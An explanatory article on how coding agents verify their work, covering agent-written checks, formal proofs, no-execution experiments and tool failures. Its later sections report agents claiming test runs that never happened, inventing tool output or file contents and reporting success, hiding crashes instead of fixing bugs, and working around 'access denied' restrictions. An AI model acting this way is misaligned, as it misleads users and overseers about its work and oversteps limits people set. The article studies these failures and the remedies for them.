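If the checks were too weak, agents might be able to write stronger ones. Yin and colleagues tested how well agents do this. For each of 222 tasks, they gave an agent the instructions and working environment it would normally use to solve the task, and asked it to write a program that could judge anyone's solution. They then tried these programs on 4,993 hidden cases, which included correct solutions of several kinds, ordinary mistakes and deliberate attempts to fool the check.

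GPT-6 Astra did best of 19 models run in the same harness. Its checks rejected 94.6% of the bad solutions but accepted only 67.4% of the good ones. All the models had this imbalance, rejecting between 79% and 96% of bad solutions and accepting between 21% and 70% of good ones.

Most of the wrong rejections came from checks that rejected everything. In one task, a check used a list of keywords to count office items. The list left out headphones, so the check found two items instead of three and rejected all nine correct solutions.

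The agents could test their checks before submitting them, but they often used examples that shared the check's mistaken assumption. For a bug in the web framework Django, an agent's check rejected changes to a file that a valid fix could edit. The agent's own sample fix edited a different file, so the check accepted it and the agent didn't notice the problem. Asking GPT-6 Astra to reason harder made almost no difference to its overall score.

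These agents were usually too strict, but an agent that tests its own fix can be too lenient. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a much smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, and found that its tests accepted many incorrect fixes. The agent may build the same misunderstanding into both the fix and the test.

One way the researchers improved the tests was to run each one with and without the fix. A test that passed both times received no credit because it gave no evidence that the fix did anything. A search method built around this comparison resolved 52.8% of SWE-bench Verified, while eight separate attempts resolved 46.8% and took about twice as many steps.

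They also trained the model to write tests that catch deliberately broken code. The same idea works on `shipping`. If someone changes `>=` to `>` in the correct version, both of the colleague's tests still pass, which shows that neither one checks a $50 order.

This, together with an earlier round of training on example runs, raised the model's resolve rate on 270 held-out tasks from 31.9% to 43.0%. The share of accepted fixes that were correct rose from 26.8% to 41.7%. More than half of the accepted fixes were still wrong, although this share also depends on how many wrong fixes were in the collection the researchers used.

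### What a proof guarantees

Formal verification is the strongest kind of check. It uses a mathematical proof to show that a program meets a specification for every input that the specification covers. For `shipping`, the specification could be:

> For every total, the result is 0 if the total is at least 50, and 5 otherwise.

The last version in the table meets this specification. Nobody could prove that the other three do, because each gives the wrong result for at least one total. For the version with `>`, the only such total is exactly $50.

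A program called a proof checker examines every step of a proof. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes writing proofs a particularly good job for language models. If a model invents a step that doesn't follow, the checker rejects the proof and the agent has to try again. The checker is small, so people can examine it thoroughly.

Formal verification used to take too much work for most software. Proving the core of the seL4 operating system correct took about 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, 2026). A proof checker checks them, so nobody has to read them all.

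The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by running open-source software on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. They come with small programs that pass these inputs to their code. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 of these programs. They address whether each program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

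Ordinary testing could not establish this, because the number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits and even trillions of tests would cover almost none of them. Claude also found bugs that people had missed for years, and had to fix some of them before it could complete a proof.

But a program can exit normally and still give the wrong answer. A library that read $1,299.00 as $12.99 could still meet this specification. The proofs also apply only to a mathematical model of one kind of processor, RISC-V, running Linux. They don't cover larger inputs or library code that none of the 239 starting points reach.

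"This program doesn't crash" is a convenient specification because nearly everyone wants it and it applies to nearly any software. The shop's shipping rules need their own specification, and an agent writing it can misread the owner's request, just as it can when writing tests. The agent might also write a specification that is true but too weak. For example, "the result is always 0 or 5" holds for all four versions of `shipping`, including the one that charges everybody.

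A person can review the specification instead of the code, which saves a lot of work when the specification is much shorter. The shop's owner could read the `shipping` specification and notice that it doesn't mention discount codes. For a function this simple, though, the specification is about as long as the code.

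## What happens when an agent cannot run code

Premise 6 of the argument for outside feedback is that nothing else can replace it. If so, an agent that can't run code should do much worse than one that can, however carefully it reads. Several groups tested this in 2026. On SWE-bench, forbidding agents to run code lowered their resolve rates by at most a few percentage points. Running code mattered more for Linux kernel crashes, changes to whole codebases and system administration.

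### Forbidding agents to run code

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, first looked at how often agents run tests when nobody restricts them. In 7,745 public records of SWE-bench attempts, agents averaged 8.8 test runs per task. The number varied widely, with the OpenHands harness averaging 18.7 runs with Claude Sonnet 4 and mini-SWE-agent averaging two with GPT-5.2.

The researchers then gave the same 200 tasks to three agents: Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, and the open-source OpenCode with a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Each agent attempted every task under five settings, for 3,000 attempts in total:

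- *Prohibited*: The prompt told the agent not to run tests or project scripts. The researchers also left out the libraries that the project needs.
- *One run* and *three runs*: The agent had a budget of one or three points. Running tests cost one point, and running a Python script cost 0.3.
- *Cost-aware*: The agent could run anything, but the prompt asked it to keep the cost in mind.
- *Unrestricted*: The prompt set no limits.

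| Agent | Tasks | Prohibited | One run | Three runs | Cost-aware | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Lite | 63% | 61% | 62% | 63% | 64% |
| Claude Code | Verified | 64% | 64% | 65% | 67% | 67% |
| Codex | Lite | 74% | 68% | 69% | 71% | 73% |
| Codex | Verified | 73% | 72% | 73% | 71% | 75% |
| OpenCode | Lite | 7% | 14% | 7% | 9% | 6% |
| OpenCode | Verified | 13% | 17% | 11% | 13% | 14% |

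Claude Code and Codex succeeded an average of 1.25 percentage points more often with unrestricted code execution than when execution was prohibited. Across the two agents' 400 pairs of attempts, only the unrestricted attempt succeeded in 21 pairs and only the attempt without execution succeeded in 16, a difference that chance could easily produce.

When Claude Code was not allowed to run code, it used 56% to 62% fewer tokens and took about half as long. Codex used only 1% to 14% fewer tokens, because test output was already a small part of what it processed.

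Despite the ban in the prompt, Claude Code still started about 0.8 test runs per task, though only half of these showed whether a test had passed. To rule out these runs as an explanation, the researchers blocked the test commands in the harness and repeated the 100 Verified tasks. Claude Code resolved 63% of them, compared with 67% when it could run anything.

OpenCode did best when it could run code only once. About a quarter of its attempts then ended without any change to the code, compared with about half when it had no limit on runs. Lin and colleagues think test output crowded out everything else, because OpenCode's model could take in only about 65,000 tokens.

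### Why running code helped so little

One reason is that the stronger agents could find the bug by reading. On tasks they solved both with and without execution, Claude Code and Codex edited a correct file more than 95% of the time in either setting. Claude Code ran code before its first edit on 55% of these tasks. About half of those runs gave it no clue to the bug's location, for example because a missing library stopped the program or the tests passed.

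The other reason is that running code after an edit seldom led to a better fix. In 54% to 66% of Claude Code's and Codex's attempts, the agent made one edit and never changed it. When the agents failed a task in both settings, their own checks had usually not revealed a problem. Of the failures in which the agent ran code after editing, 81% of Claude Code's and all of Codex's included at least one passing run. This measure is fairly loose, since a passing run might have tested something unrelated or come before a failing one. But it fits Cuadron and Gupta's finding that passing its own tests barely lowered the chance that an agent had made a mistake.

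In the shipping example, an agent that wrote `total > 50` and tried only $20 and $80 orders would see both tests pass. It would then submit the same code as it would have without running anything.

SWE-bench makes this more likely because it withholds the tests that check the fix. The experiment therefore measures how much agents gain from running checks they choose themselves. An agent has a much better reason to run code when a programmer gives it a failing test, as in the price example.

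Lin and colleagues checked whether execution helps more with harder bugs, measuring difficulty by how many separate places in the code the human fix had changed. On the 13 Verified tasks with four or more such places, Claude Code resolved six without execution and three with it, while Codex did equally well either way. These results give no sign that execution helps with complicated bugs, though 13 tasks are too few to show that it hurts.

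### What the ban left in place

Agents under the ban could still search the project, read and edit files, use the shell, and run short calculations in a basic Python interpreter. In the price example, such an agent could have opened the test file, seen the space before the dollar sign and tried `float(" $1299.00".strip("$"))` in the interpreter. Because the agents kept these tools, the experiment shows only what happens when an agent can't run the project, not what happens when it has no shell.

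This is also only absence at run time. A model that had never seen a test result might depend on execution much more.

The bugs are mostly small and come from well-known Python projects, so the models may have memorized some of the fixes. Lin and colleagues offer two arguments against this, but neither is very strong. The first is that an agent's changes with and without execution were identical in only 24% of cases for Claude Code and 1% for Codex. However, a model that had memorized what was wrong could still write the fix differently each time. The second is that Qwen2.5-Coder's training data predates SWE-bench Verified, but Verified is a selection from tasks published in 2023, and their fixes had been on GitHub even longer.

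A difference that isn't statistically significant can still be real, so the researchers also ran an equivalence test to check whether the plausible range for each difference lay entirely within five percentage points of zero. Of the six comparisons, only Codex on Verified passed, with a range from 0.8 points in favor of the ban to 4.8 points in favor of execution. The others had too few tasks to settle the question. Pooling the 400 pairs from Claude Code and Codex gives a rough 95% range from 1.7 points in favor of the ban to 4.2 in favor of execution, which is consistent with execution providing a benefit of three or four points.

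Newer models have since overtaken all three. *Harness Engineering for Software Engineering via Modular Executable Dev-Primitives* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that mini-SWE-agent with GPT-5.6 Sol was resolving 96.2% of Verified by October 2026.

### Asking for more tests or fewer

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examines whether agents that were free to run code wrote new tests. The study began with 3,000 public runs in which six models each attempted all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks using mini-SWE-agent.

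| Model | Tasks where it wrote a test file | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

GPT-5.2 almost never wrote a test file, yet it came within three points of the best model. But the models differ in many other ways, so we can't tell from the table what the tests contributed. To find out more, the researchers changed the prompts for four of the models and collected another 2,000 runs.

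When asked to write at least one new test file per task, GPT-5.2 did so on an additional 93% of tasks and produced 20% more text. It solved 359 tasks, the same number as before, because it solved 27 that it had previously failed and failed 27 that it had previously solved. Gemini 3 Pro, given the same instruction, solved 366 tasks, down from 371.

Kimi and DeepSeek received the opposite instruction. With it, Kimi solved 304 tasks instead of 317 and used about half as many input tokens. DeepSeek solved 291 instead of 300 and used a third fewer input tokens.

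None of these changes in the number of solved tasks is statistically significant, but Chen and colleagues warn that this doesn't show the agents are equally effective with fewer tests. Kimi's resolve rate could plausibly have fallen by as much as 6.4 points. The researchers also ran each prompt only once per task, and some of GPT-5.2's 54 changed outcomes would probably have differed even if it had received the original prompt twice.

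The agents could still run the project's existing tests and try out short pieces of code, so the experiment is only about writing new test files. Those files often differed from ordinary tests. On the tasks it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of 20 statements that printed a value and only five that checked one, so it apparently used many of the files to observe the program. A printed value can expose a mistake only if the model notices that the value is wrong.

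### Working out what code does by reading it

An agent that can't run the project has to predict what the code will do. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026) tested how well agents do this by showing them two changes written for the same task and asking whether both would get the same test results.

One of their examples comes from Django. The task was to print years before 1000 with two digits, so that the year 476 becomes 76. Two agents had proposed fixes, which come down to these two expressions:

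```
format(year, "04d")[-2:]    # Patch 1
'%02d' % (year % 100)       # Patch 2
```

Patch 1 appears to turn 476 into the text `0476` and keep the last two characters. Patch 2 takes the remainder after dividing by 100. An agent reasoning freely concluded that both give 76.

Patch 1 crashes because it passes a number to a function called `format` that expects a date. Python has a built-in `format`, but the file that the patch changes defines its own on line 340, which hides the built-in one within that file. Programmers call this shadowing. Running the code once would have revealed the problem, but someone only reading it has to suspect that `format` might not be the built-in function.

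Ugare and Chandra therefore gave the agent a template. The agent has to write down what each patch changes, then predict whether each test will pass and trace the code path that leads to that result. If the patches differ, it has to name a test that shows the difference. In the Django case, tracing the call led the agent to search for the definition of `format`, and it found the one on line 340.

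The researchers tested the template on two sets of patches. The first contained 170 pairs chosen to be difficult, including patches that looked alike but got different test results. The second paired 200 patches from an agent with the human fixes. In both sets the agent could read the official tests but not run them.

| Patches | Model | Free reasoning | With the template |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 difficult pairs | Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.2% | 88.8% |
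| 200 compared with the human fix | Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.0% | 93.0% |
| 200 compared with the human fix | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.5% | 91.5% |

Guessing would be right about half the time. On the second set, a simple measure of how similar the two texts were reached 73%. The template made agents slower. Opus 4.5 took 28 steps instead of 10 on the difficult pairs.

Opus 4.5 still made three kinds of error on the second set. Sometimes it assumed what a function did instead of following the code to the end. When the source code of an outside library wasn't available, it guessed what a function did from its name. It also sometimes noticed a real difference between the patches but wrongly decided that the difference wouldn't affect any test. About half of the 19 remaining errors on the difficult pairs were missed differences in the results.

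An agent that fills in the template can also argue in detail for a wrong answer. In a separate set of questions about code, one agent carefully traced five functions but missed later code that already handled the problem it had found.

An accuracy of 93% is impressive for reading alone, but the agent had the official tests to read and a human fix to compare with. An agent working on a new bug has neither. Cuadron and Gupta's reviewers had only the request and the code, and they did much worse even though they could run programs.

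### Other judges that don't run code

Some developers have an agent attempt the same task many times and then choose the best result. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues tested ways of choosing in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026). In their method, an agent explores the project and writes a checklist for the fix, with items such as handling a particular edge case or leaving unrelated files alone. Another model then grades each attempt against the checklist without running the code.

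They collected 16 attempts at each Verified task from two models and compared several ways of picking one:

| How to pick one of 16 attempts | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Run tests written by an agent | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Ask a model to judge each attempt directly | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Grade with the checklist | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Run the official tests | 51.4% | 65.6% |

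The checklist worked better than running agent-written tests, but running the official tests worked much better than either. The quality of the check seems to have mattered more than whether it involved running code.

The checklist also caught some problems that the official tests missed. Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5 review cases where a patch passed the tests but scored poorly on the checklist. GPT-5 rated 54% of the checklist's objections as useful, most often because the patch had missed the root cause or an edge case. Many of the other objections called for one particular fix when several would have worked.

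Developers can also train a model to judge patches. *Scalable Supervision for Software Agents via Patch Reasoning* (2025) describes one that does this without tests or a reference fix. However, it learned from patches that had already been tested, so the correct answers used in training still came from running code. The paper doesn't present the model as a replacement for good tests.

*PATCHEVAL* (2025) compared language models' judgments of security fixes with the results of running unit tests and programs that exploit the vulnerability. The two agreed about 80% of the time. In one case, the tests correctly showed that a fix worked, but a model could mistake the fix for a failure. The paper recommends relying on a model's judgment only where an approximate answer is good enough.

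### When the source code doesn't contain the answer

A careful reader could find the second `format` function because it was in the project's code, but reading the code can't answer some questions. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026) tested whether models could predict which of two machine-learning programs would score better. Over 18,438 pairs, DeepSeek-V3.2 was right 61.5% of the time and GPT-5.1 58.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. The score depends on the data as well as the code, and even machine-learning experts usually have to run the experiment.

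An agent that cannot run code also has trouble judging how fast it is, because speed depends on the hardware. Many of the experiments on speed involve GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. In *SpecGen* (2026), two models repeatedly tried to write faster kernels, and only 36% and 41% of their attempts worked well enough for the harness to measure their speed. Some of the rest compiled but computed the wrong numbers.

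An agent can also use a profiler, a tool that measures where a program spends its time. *Less is more* (2026) reports that agents made kernels 1.20 times as fast without profiler data and 1.38 times as fast with data chosen to suit each kernel. The benefit was smaller in *AReaL-TIK* (2026), where an agent that learned only whether its code was correct and how long it took reached a speedup of about 2.45, compared with 2.52 with detailed measurements. The harness ran the code in both experiments, so they measure the value of more detailed feedback and are weak evidence about the effect of having none.

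A profiler can also change which code an agent edits. Many Python projects contain parts written in faster languages such as C. The agent in *PerfAgent* (2026) changed such low-level code on 48% of tasks when it had a profiler, while a standard agent did so on 31%. It also got better results on tasks where human experts had changed low-level code.

Programs can also go wrong in ways that their output doesn't show. *Self-Evolving Code-with-Image Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that writes code to work with images and gradually improves its method. When it gets stuck, it normally runs code again to look for the fault. The researchers made it read the records of earlier runs instead, and its average improvement fell from 19.7 points to 13.7. The loss was largest on image transformation tasks, where the fault is often in an intermediate result that the program doesn't print. On perception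 tasks, the system did slightly better without the extra runs.

### Crashes in the Linux kernel

The largest effect in a direct comparison comes from a study of crashes in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. In *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs*, Huang, Mathai and colleagues (2026) collected 534 crashes that an automated testing tool had found. They gave mini-SWE-agent, running Gemini 3 Pro, the source code, a report of each crash and a program that triggers it. In one setting, the agent could also build the changed kernel and check whether the crash still happened.

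The agent stopped 58% of the kernel crashes without a check that ran the crash-triggering program, and 75% with it. The check may have helped partly because kernel crashes are hard to understand from the code alone. The kernel has more than 20 million lines, and many of the crashes don't happen every time. The check was also much better than the ones agents invent for themselves on SWE-bench, because the researchers later used the same program for grading.

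But a patch can stop a crash without fixing the bug. Some patches made the kernel return early, before it reached the faulty code. A language model compared each patch with the developers' fix, and the share that matched hardly changed, from 15.0% without the check to 15.3% with it. Matching is a strict standard, since a different fix can also be correct. Still, the share of correct fixes could have risen by much less than 17 points, because an agent that can test for a crash may learn to hide it.

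The check was also slow. One run of a kernel that compiled took about 20 minutes. The agent spent an average of 33 minutes per bug waiting for these runs and less than five minutes waiting for the model.

### Long builds and system administration

Jin and colleagues tested a harness on four kinds of work, with and without execution feedback. Removing one part of a system and running the same tasks again is called an ablation. The table shows their results with GPT-5.6 Sol.

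| Tasks | With execution feedback | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (bug fixes) | 97.0% | 93.8% |
| SWE Refactor Bench (moving a whole codebase to other technology) | 31.0% | 21.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (varied work in a terminal) | 51.8% | 43.6% |
| DevOps-Gym (building, configuring and monitoring software) | 55.4% | 48.2% |

The loss on SWE-bench was small in percentage points, but failures roughly doubled, from 15 tasks to 31. The loss is also within the range consistent with Lin and colleagues' results. The losses on the other three benchmarks were two to three times as large in percentage points.

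Moving a whole codebase may depend more on execution because a change to one file often requires changes to several others. An agent can write files that are each correct on their own but don't work together. The harness's first attempts scored 18.5% on these migrations. Three rounds of revision raised the score to 21.5% without execution feedback and to 31.0% with it.

These figures may overstate what an ordinary agent would lose. The harness assigns a separate copy of the model to each relevant file and uses the results of running the code to decide which files need more work, so without those results it also loses much of its ability to direct the work. As Jarmak points out, an ablation measures what a part contributes to one particular system. The migration benchmark also has only 20 tasks. The harness reached 80.6% on SWE-bench Verified with Qwen3-8B, which is surprisingly high for such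 a small model, so it would be good for another group to repeat the experiment.

Feedback can also make a result worse. *AgentModernize* (2026) tested agents on converting old business software to newer technology, with and without corrections from a validator. The average score over eight cases was almost the same, 23.8% without the corrections and 23.0% with them, but some individual scores changed a lot. Three cases rose from zero to between 25% and 53%, while another fell from 75.8% to 12.1% because the corrections broke code that had worked. The paper suggests going back to the best version after a bad correction. Git makes that easy if the agent can tell which version was best.

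Current models can still benefit from good checking tools. *AUDITFLOW* (2026) tested how well coding agents found errors in financial reports with and without a special environment for running accounting checks. On 100 difficult cases, the environment raised the accuracy of Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 from 83% to 91%, and that of Codex with GPT-6 Astra from 85% to 93%.

### When running code is worth the cost

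A capable agent can do most of the work of fixing a small bug in familiar code by reading the code. How much it gains from running the code depends on how often its first draft is wrong, how often running the draft exposes the mistake, and how often the agent can then repair it.

Suppose the first draft is wrong on 35% of tasks and the agent can repair half of the mistakes it discovers. A check that exposes a fifth of the mistakes would raise its success rate by 3.5 percentage points, and one that exposes nine in ten would raise it by almost 16. These numbers are invented, and they leave out correct drafts that the agent spoils after a false alarm, but they illustrate how the same agent could gain little on SWE-bench and much more on kernel crashes.

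First drafts are more likely to be wrong when the result depends on something the agent can't read, such as the hardware, the timing of events or the contents of a database. The same is probably true of code that uses unfamiliar libraries. There seems to be no direct experiment on this, but when a library's source code was missing, Opus 4.5 guessed from the function names, and a single call would have tested the guess. Large changes are also risky because the agent has to keep many files consistent.

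Whether a check exposes a mistake depends largely on where it comes from. If an agent misunderstands a request, the test it writes for its own fix is often based on the same misunderstanding, so the mistake is more likely to show up in a failing test from a colleague, a program that triggers the crash or a measured running time.

The time and effort needed to run code also vary widely. A small Python test may take a second, while a kernel build takes 20 minutes. Sometimes the hardest part is setting up the project so that it runs at all. *RAT* (2026) reports that, on 30 Python projects, Claude Code had a 33.2% success rate at this setup and a specialized harness had 76.7%. For a one-line fix in a project that nobody has set up, it may be reasonable to have the agent only read the code and let the project's own servers run the tests.

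In the price example, the test run was useful because a colleague had already written a test using a price with a space before the dollar sign. If the agent had written its own test, it would probably have used `$1,299.00`, the price in the user's request. Its first edit would have passed, and the import would still have crashed.

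## How models behave when an expected tool is missing or broken

In their experiment, Lin and colleagues told the agents in the prompt that they couldn't run the project. In practice, an agent often gets no sign that a tool is missing until a call fails, and sometimes it gets no clear sign at all. It may then do worse work and may also report a check that never happened.

Suppose the shop wants to show prices in euros. The user asks the agent to get today's exchange rate from a web service, but the service is down. The agent might respond in one of four ways:

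- *Report the failure.* It tells the user that the service is down and leaves the rate blank.
- *Find a legitimate substitute.* It gets the rate from the European Central Bank's website and names the new source.
- *Answer from memory without saying so.* It fills in a rate from the model's training data, which may be a year old.
- *Invent a result.* It reports that the service returned a rate of 1.1432.

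A remembered rate and an invented one look the same in the finished code, and neither gives the user a reason to check.

### Why a model can write a tool's output itself

A language model writes by predicting what comes next, and its training data contains many terminal sessions in which output follows a command. After writing a test command, the model can therefore easily go on to write the results.

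The harness normally prevents the model from inventing a tool's output. A tool call ends with a special marker, and the software running the model stops generating text when the marker appears. The harness then inserts the real output before the model continues. Some early harnesses stopped generation at the word "Observation:" instead.

The table returns to the price fix after the agent's first edit, when `parse_price` still can't handle the space before the dollar sign.

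| | Without the stop | With the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Command | The model writes `pytest -q tests/test_prices.py` | The model writes `pytest -q tests/test_prices.py` |
| Result | The model writes `7 passed` | The harness inserts the error message and `1 failed, 6 passed` |
| Next step | The model writes "The import is fixed." | The model changes `strip("$")` to `strip(" $")` |

The model's guess of `7 passed` is reasonable, since the first edit looked right. But once the guess is in the context, the model may treat it as a real test result.

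The stop only works if the model starts a tool call. A model can instead skip the call and write in its closing message that it ran the tests. The stop also doesn't help much if the harness fails to supply a result. In 2026, Claude Code users filed bug reports about batches of parallel tool calls in which some calls were cancelled or returned empty results, and the model described output that no tool had produced.

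*Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term "tool hallucination" for calls to tools that don't exist and for calls that give a real tool arguments it doesn't accept. A harness can catch both errors by comparing each call with its list of tools, and the model then gets an error message it can act on.

Those checks won't catch a made-up value in a valid argument. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes an agent for factory data, built on Qwen3-32B, that was asked about defects at a bonding station. The agent made up an identifier, the database correctly returned no matching records, and the agent reported that the station's quality was excellent. In a later experiment with 72 tool calls, the model made up 43% of the identifiers.

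### False claims about running code

In April 2025, the research lab Transluce published an investigation of a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3. The model often claimed to have run code, though it had no tool for doing so. In one conversation, the user asked for a random prime number, and o3 gave one that it said it had tested with a program. When the user pointed out that the number was divisible by 3, o3 blamed a copying mistake. In another conversation, it claimed to have used a laptop outside ChatGPT. Transluce was looking for surprising behavior, so these conversations don't show how often o3 made such claims in ordinary use.

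OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives figures for similar situations. OpenAI counted a response as deceptive if it misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions, whether or not the model intended to deceive.

| Situation | Deceptive responses, o3 | Deceptive responses, GPT-5 with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| The web browsing tool is broken | 61% | 11% |
| Something prevents the agent from completing a coding task | 47% | 17% |
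| The question is about an image that isn't there | 87% | 9% |

In conversations typical of real use, an automated monitor flagged 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's for deception. Those flags cover every kind of deception, including many cases unrelated to tools, and OpenAI estimated that about one in five was mistaken.

Newer models seem to do better, but it is hard to tell from the published figures by how much. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which models were given a task that would normally need a web search, but the search tool was unavailable. Testers checked whether the models admitted this in their final message. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to do so ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In coding tasks, Sol made misleading claims about its work four times as often as Astra.

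The card's text gives only these ratios, so a tenfold improvement could mean a drop from 50% to 5% or from 1% to 0.1%. OpenAI also chose coding tasks likely to provoke false claims and left out the instructions its own products use to discourage such claims, so the rates in everyday use should be lower.

Anthropic runs a similar test with requests that call for an unavailable tool. According to the news report *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 scored 89.5%, so it presumably mishandled about one request in ten. Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model, did better than any earlier Claude model on nearly every honesty measure, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of its system card.

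An invented result can also outlast the conversation. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes an agent that couldn't download a file because the download tool was unavailable. It made up the contents, saved them under the expected name and reported success. In a coding project, an agent in a later session could open such a file, or find it in a commit, and see no sign that the contents were made up.

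### Does training reward false claims?

OpenAI thinks models can learn to deceive during reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores their answers and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Suppose the grader gives 1 point for an answer that looks finished and correct, and nothing for admitting failure. If the grader accepts a false claim of success 30% of the time, the claim scores 0.3 points on average, so training favors it over admitting failure. Training would favor the honest admission if it scored half a point instead.

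OpenAI applied this idea to GPT-5 by giving it tasks that were partly or entirely impossible, some with disabled tools or tools that returned error codes, and rewarding it for admitting that it couldn't finish. GPT-5's lower deception rates in the table fit the explanation, but it differs from o3 in many other ways, and the tests resembled the training tasks. Comparing two copies of the same model, with only one trained to admit failure through these rewards, would give much better evidence.

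There are other possible causes. Transluce pointed out that o3 couldn't see its reasoning from earlier turns, so it may have had to guess when a user asked how it had reached an answer. Halstead and Westover found that o3-mini sometimes claimed to have completed tasks it couldn't do. They suggested that OpenAI's method of training models to reason about written rules might encourage this, but also listed competing explanations and experiments that could tell them apart.

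### Failures that look like success

Agents handle a visible error much better than a faulty result that looks normal. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents on 30 tasks involving real files, databases, a shell and a local web server. Each task had a planned fault, such as a locked database, and another way to get the answer. The study compared the final answers from 2,100 runs with the correct ones.

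| Fault | Correct answer | Wrong answer stated as fact | Reported failure or gave no result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete data that looks normal | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Garbled output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

In one run, the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the correct figure was $48,750. It had received only half the rows, and it added them correctly without noticing that the rest were missing. Kaynar and colleagues call this fabrication, but the agent invented nothing, so the error needs a different remedy than a made-up test result does.

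To check whether the returned content caused the wrong answers, the researchers changed only what the faulty call returned. Agents gave wrong answers in 35.2% of runs when the call returned misleading partial data and in 16.0% when it returned a message that the data was unavailable.

Llama-3.1-8B, a small older model, stated a wrong answer as fact in 25.9% of runs, compared with 19.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4. DeepSeek-V4 was the reasoning model in the group, so training a model to reason doesn't necessarily make this problem worse. Some of the wrong answers, especially Llama's, might have occurred even with working tools.

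In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for a single fact from a fictional company's records, such as an account balance, and forced it to call a tool that never returned a usable value. In 688 such cases, 14.1% of the responses either stated an unsupported value or gave a false reason for not answering.

All of those responses came after a result labeled `status: ok`. When the tool returned `status: error`, the model always reported the failure honestly. When the label was `ok` but the value was `[REDACTED]`, 45.3% of responses were dishonest by the researchers' definition. That definition counts repeating the useless value as dishonest, although a reply like "Your balance is [REDACTED]" would mislead very few people.

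The two experiments seem to disagree about missing data. Cutting off the output produced the most wrong answers in Kaynar and colleagues' study, but led to a dishonest response only 3.5% of the time in Sethi and colleagues' study. This is probably because Sethi and colleagues cut off the one value the user wanted, which left a more obvious gap than cutting off half a table of sales, where the remaining rows can still be added up.

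Coding agents often receive incomplete output that looks complete. A harness may shorten a long log, or a search may skip a folder it can't read. None of the models in these experiments was among the strongest of late 2026, so the percentages probably overstate the problem for current coding agents.

### When a workaround goes too far

Users often want an agent to work around a failure, but the workaround can bypass a restriction that somebody set on purpose. In most of Kaynar and colleagues' runs, an agent that lacked permission to read a file could not change the file's permissions. When the researchers allowed this, DeepSeek-V4's success rate on those tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. They count changing the permissions as a successful recovery.

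In one test for GPT-6 Astra's system card, models doing office work ran into a barrier such as an "access denied" error. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 19%. OpenAI counts this as a failure because it wants its models to respect the warning, even though most of the situations were low-stakes.

An error message usually doesn't show whether a restriction is deliberate. If `prices.py` is read-only because someone copied it carelessly, most users would be happy for the agent to fix it. If the read-only file holds the live database's password, they would want the agent to stop and ask. An agent that can't tell which case it is in should probably ask, which interrupts the user only briefly.

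### What reduces false reports

Researchers have measured several remedies that don't require retraining the model. The first two rows below come from Kaynar and colleagues and the others from Sethi and colleagues. The two studies define a misleading answer differently, so the rates are comparable only within each study.

| Remedy | Misleading answers before | Misleading answers after |
|---|---|---|
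| Tell the agent to report unavailable data and never make up a value | 17.3% | 13.7% |
| Have a second model and a program check the agent's work against tool outputs | 17.3% | 10.8% |
| Tell the model to check that the result contains the requested value | 14.1% | 6.5% |
| Require a line reading `OK` or `FAILED` before the answer | 14.1% | 0.9% |

The required line probably works so well because it gives the model something to write other than an answer. Sethi and colleagues found no instructions for handling tool failures in the prompts of nine popular frameworks for building agents. Adding the line to the prompt of one of them, CrewAI, reduced dishonest responses from 28.3% to 6.1%. A program can also read the line and alert the user. However, every tool in the experiment failed, so we don't know how often a model would write `FAILED` when a tool had worked.

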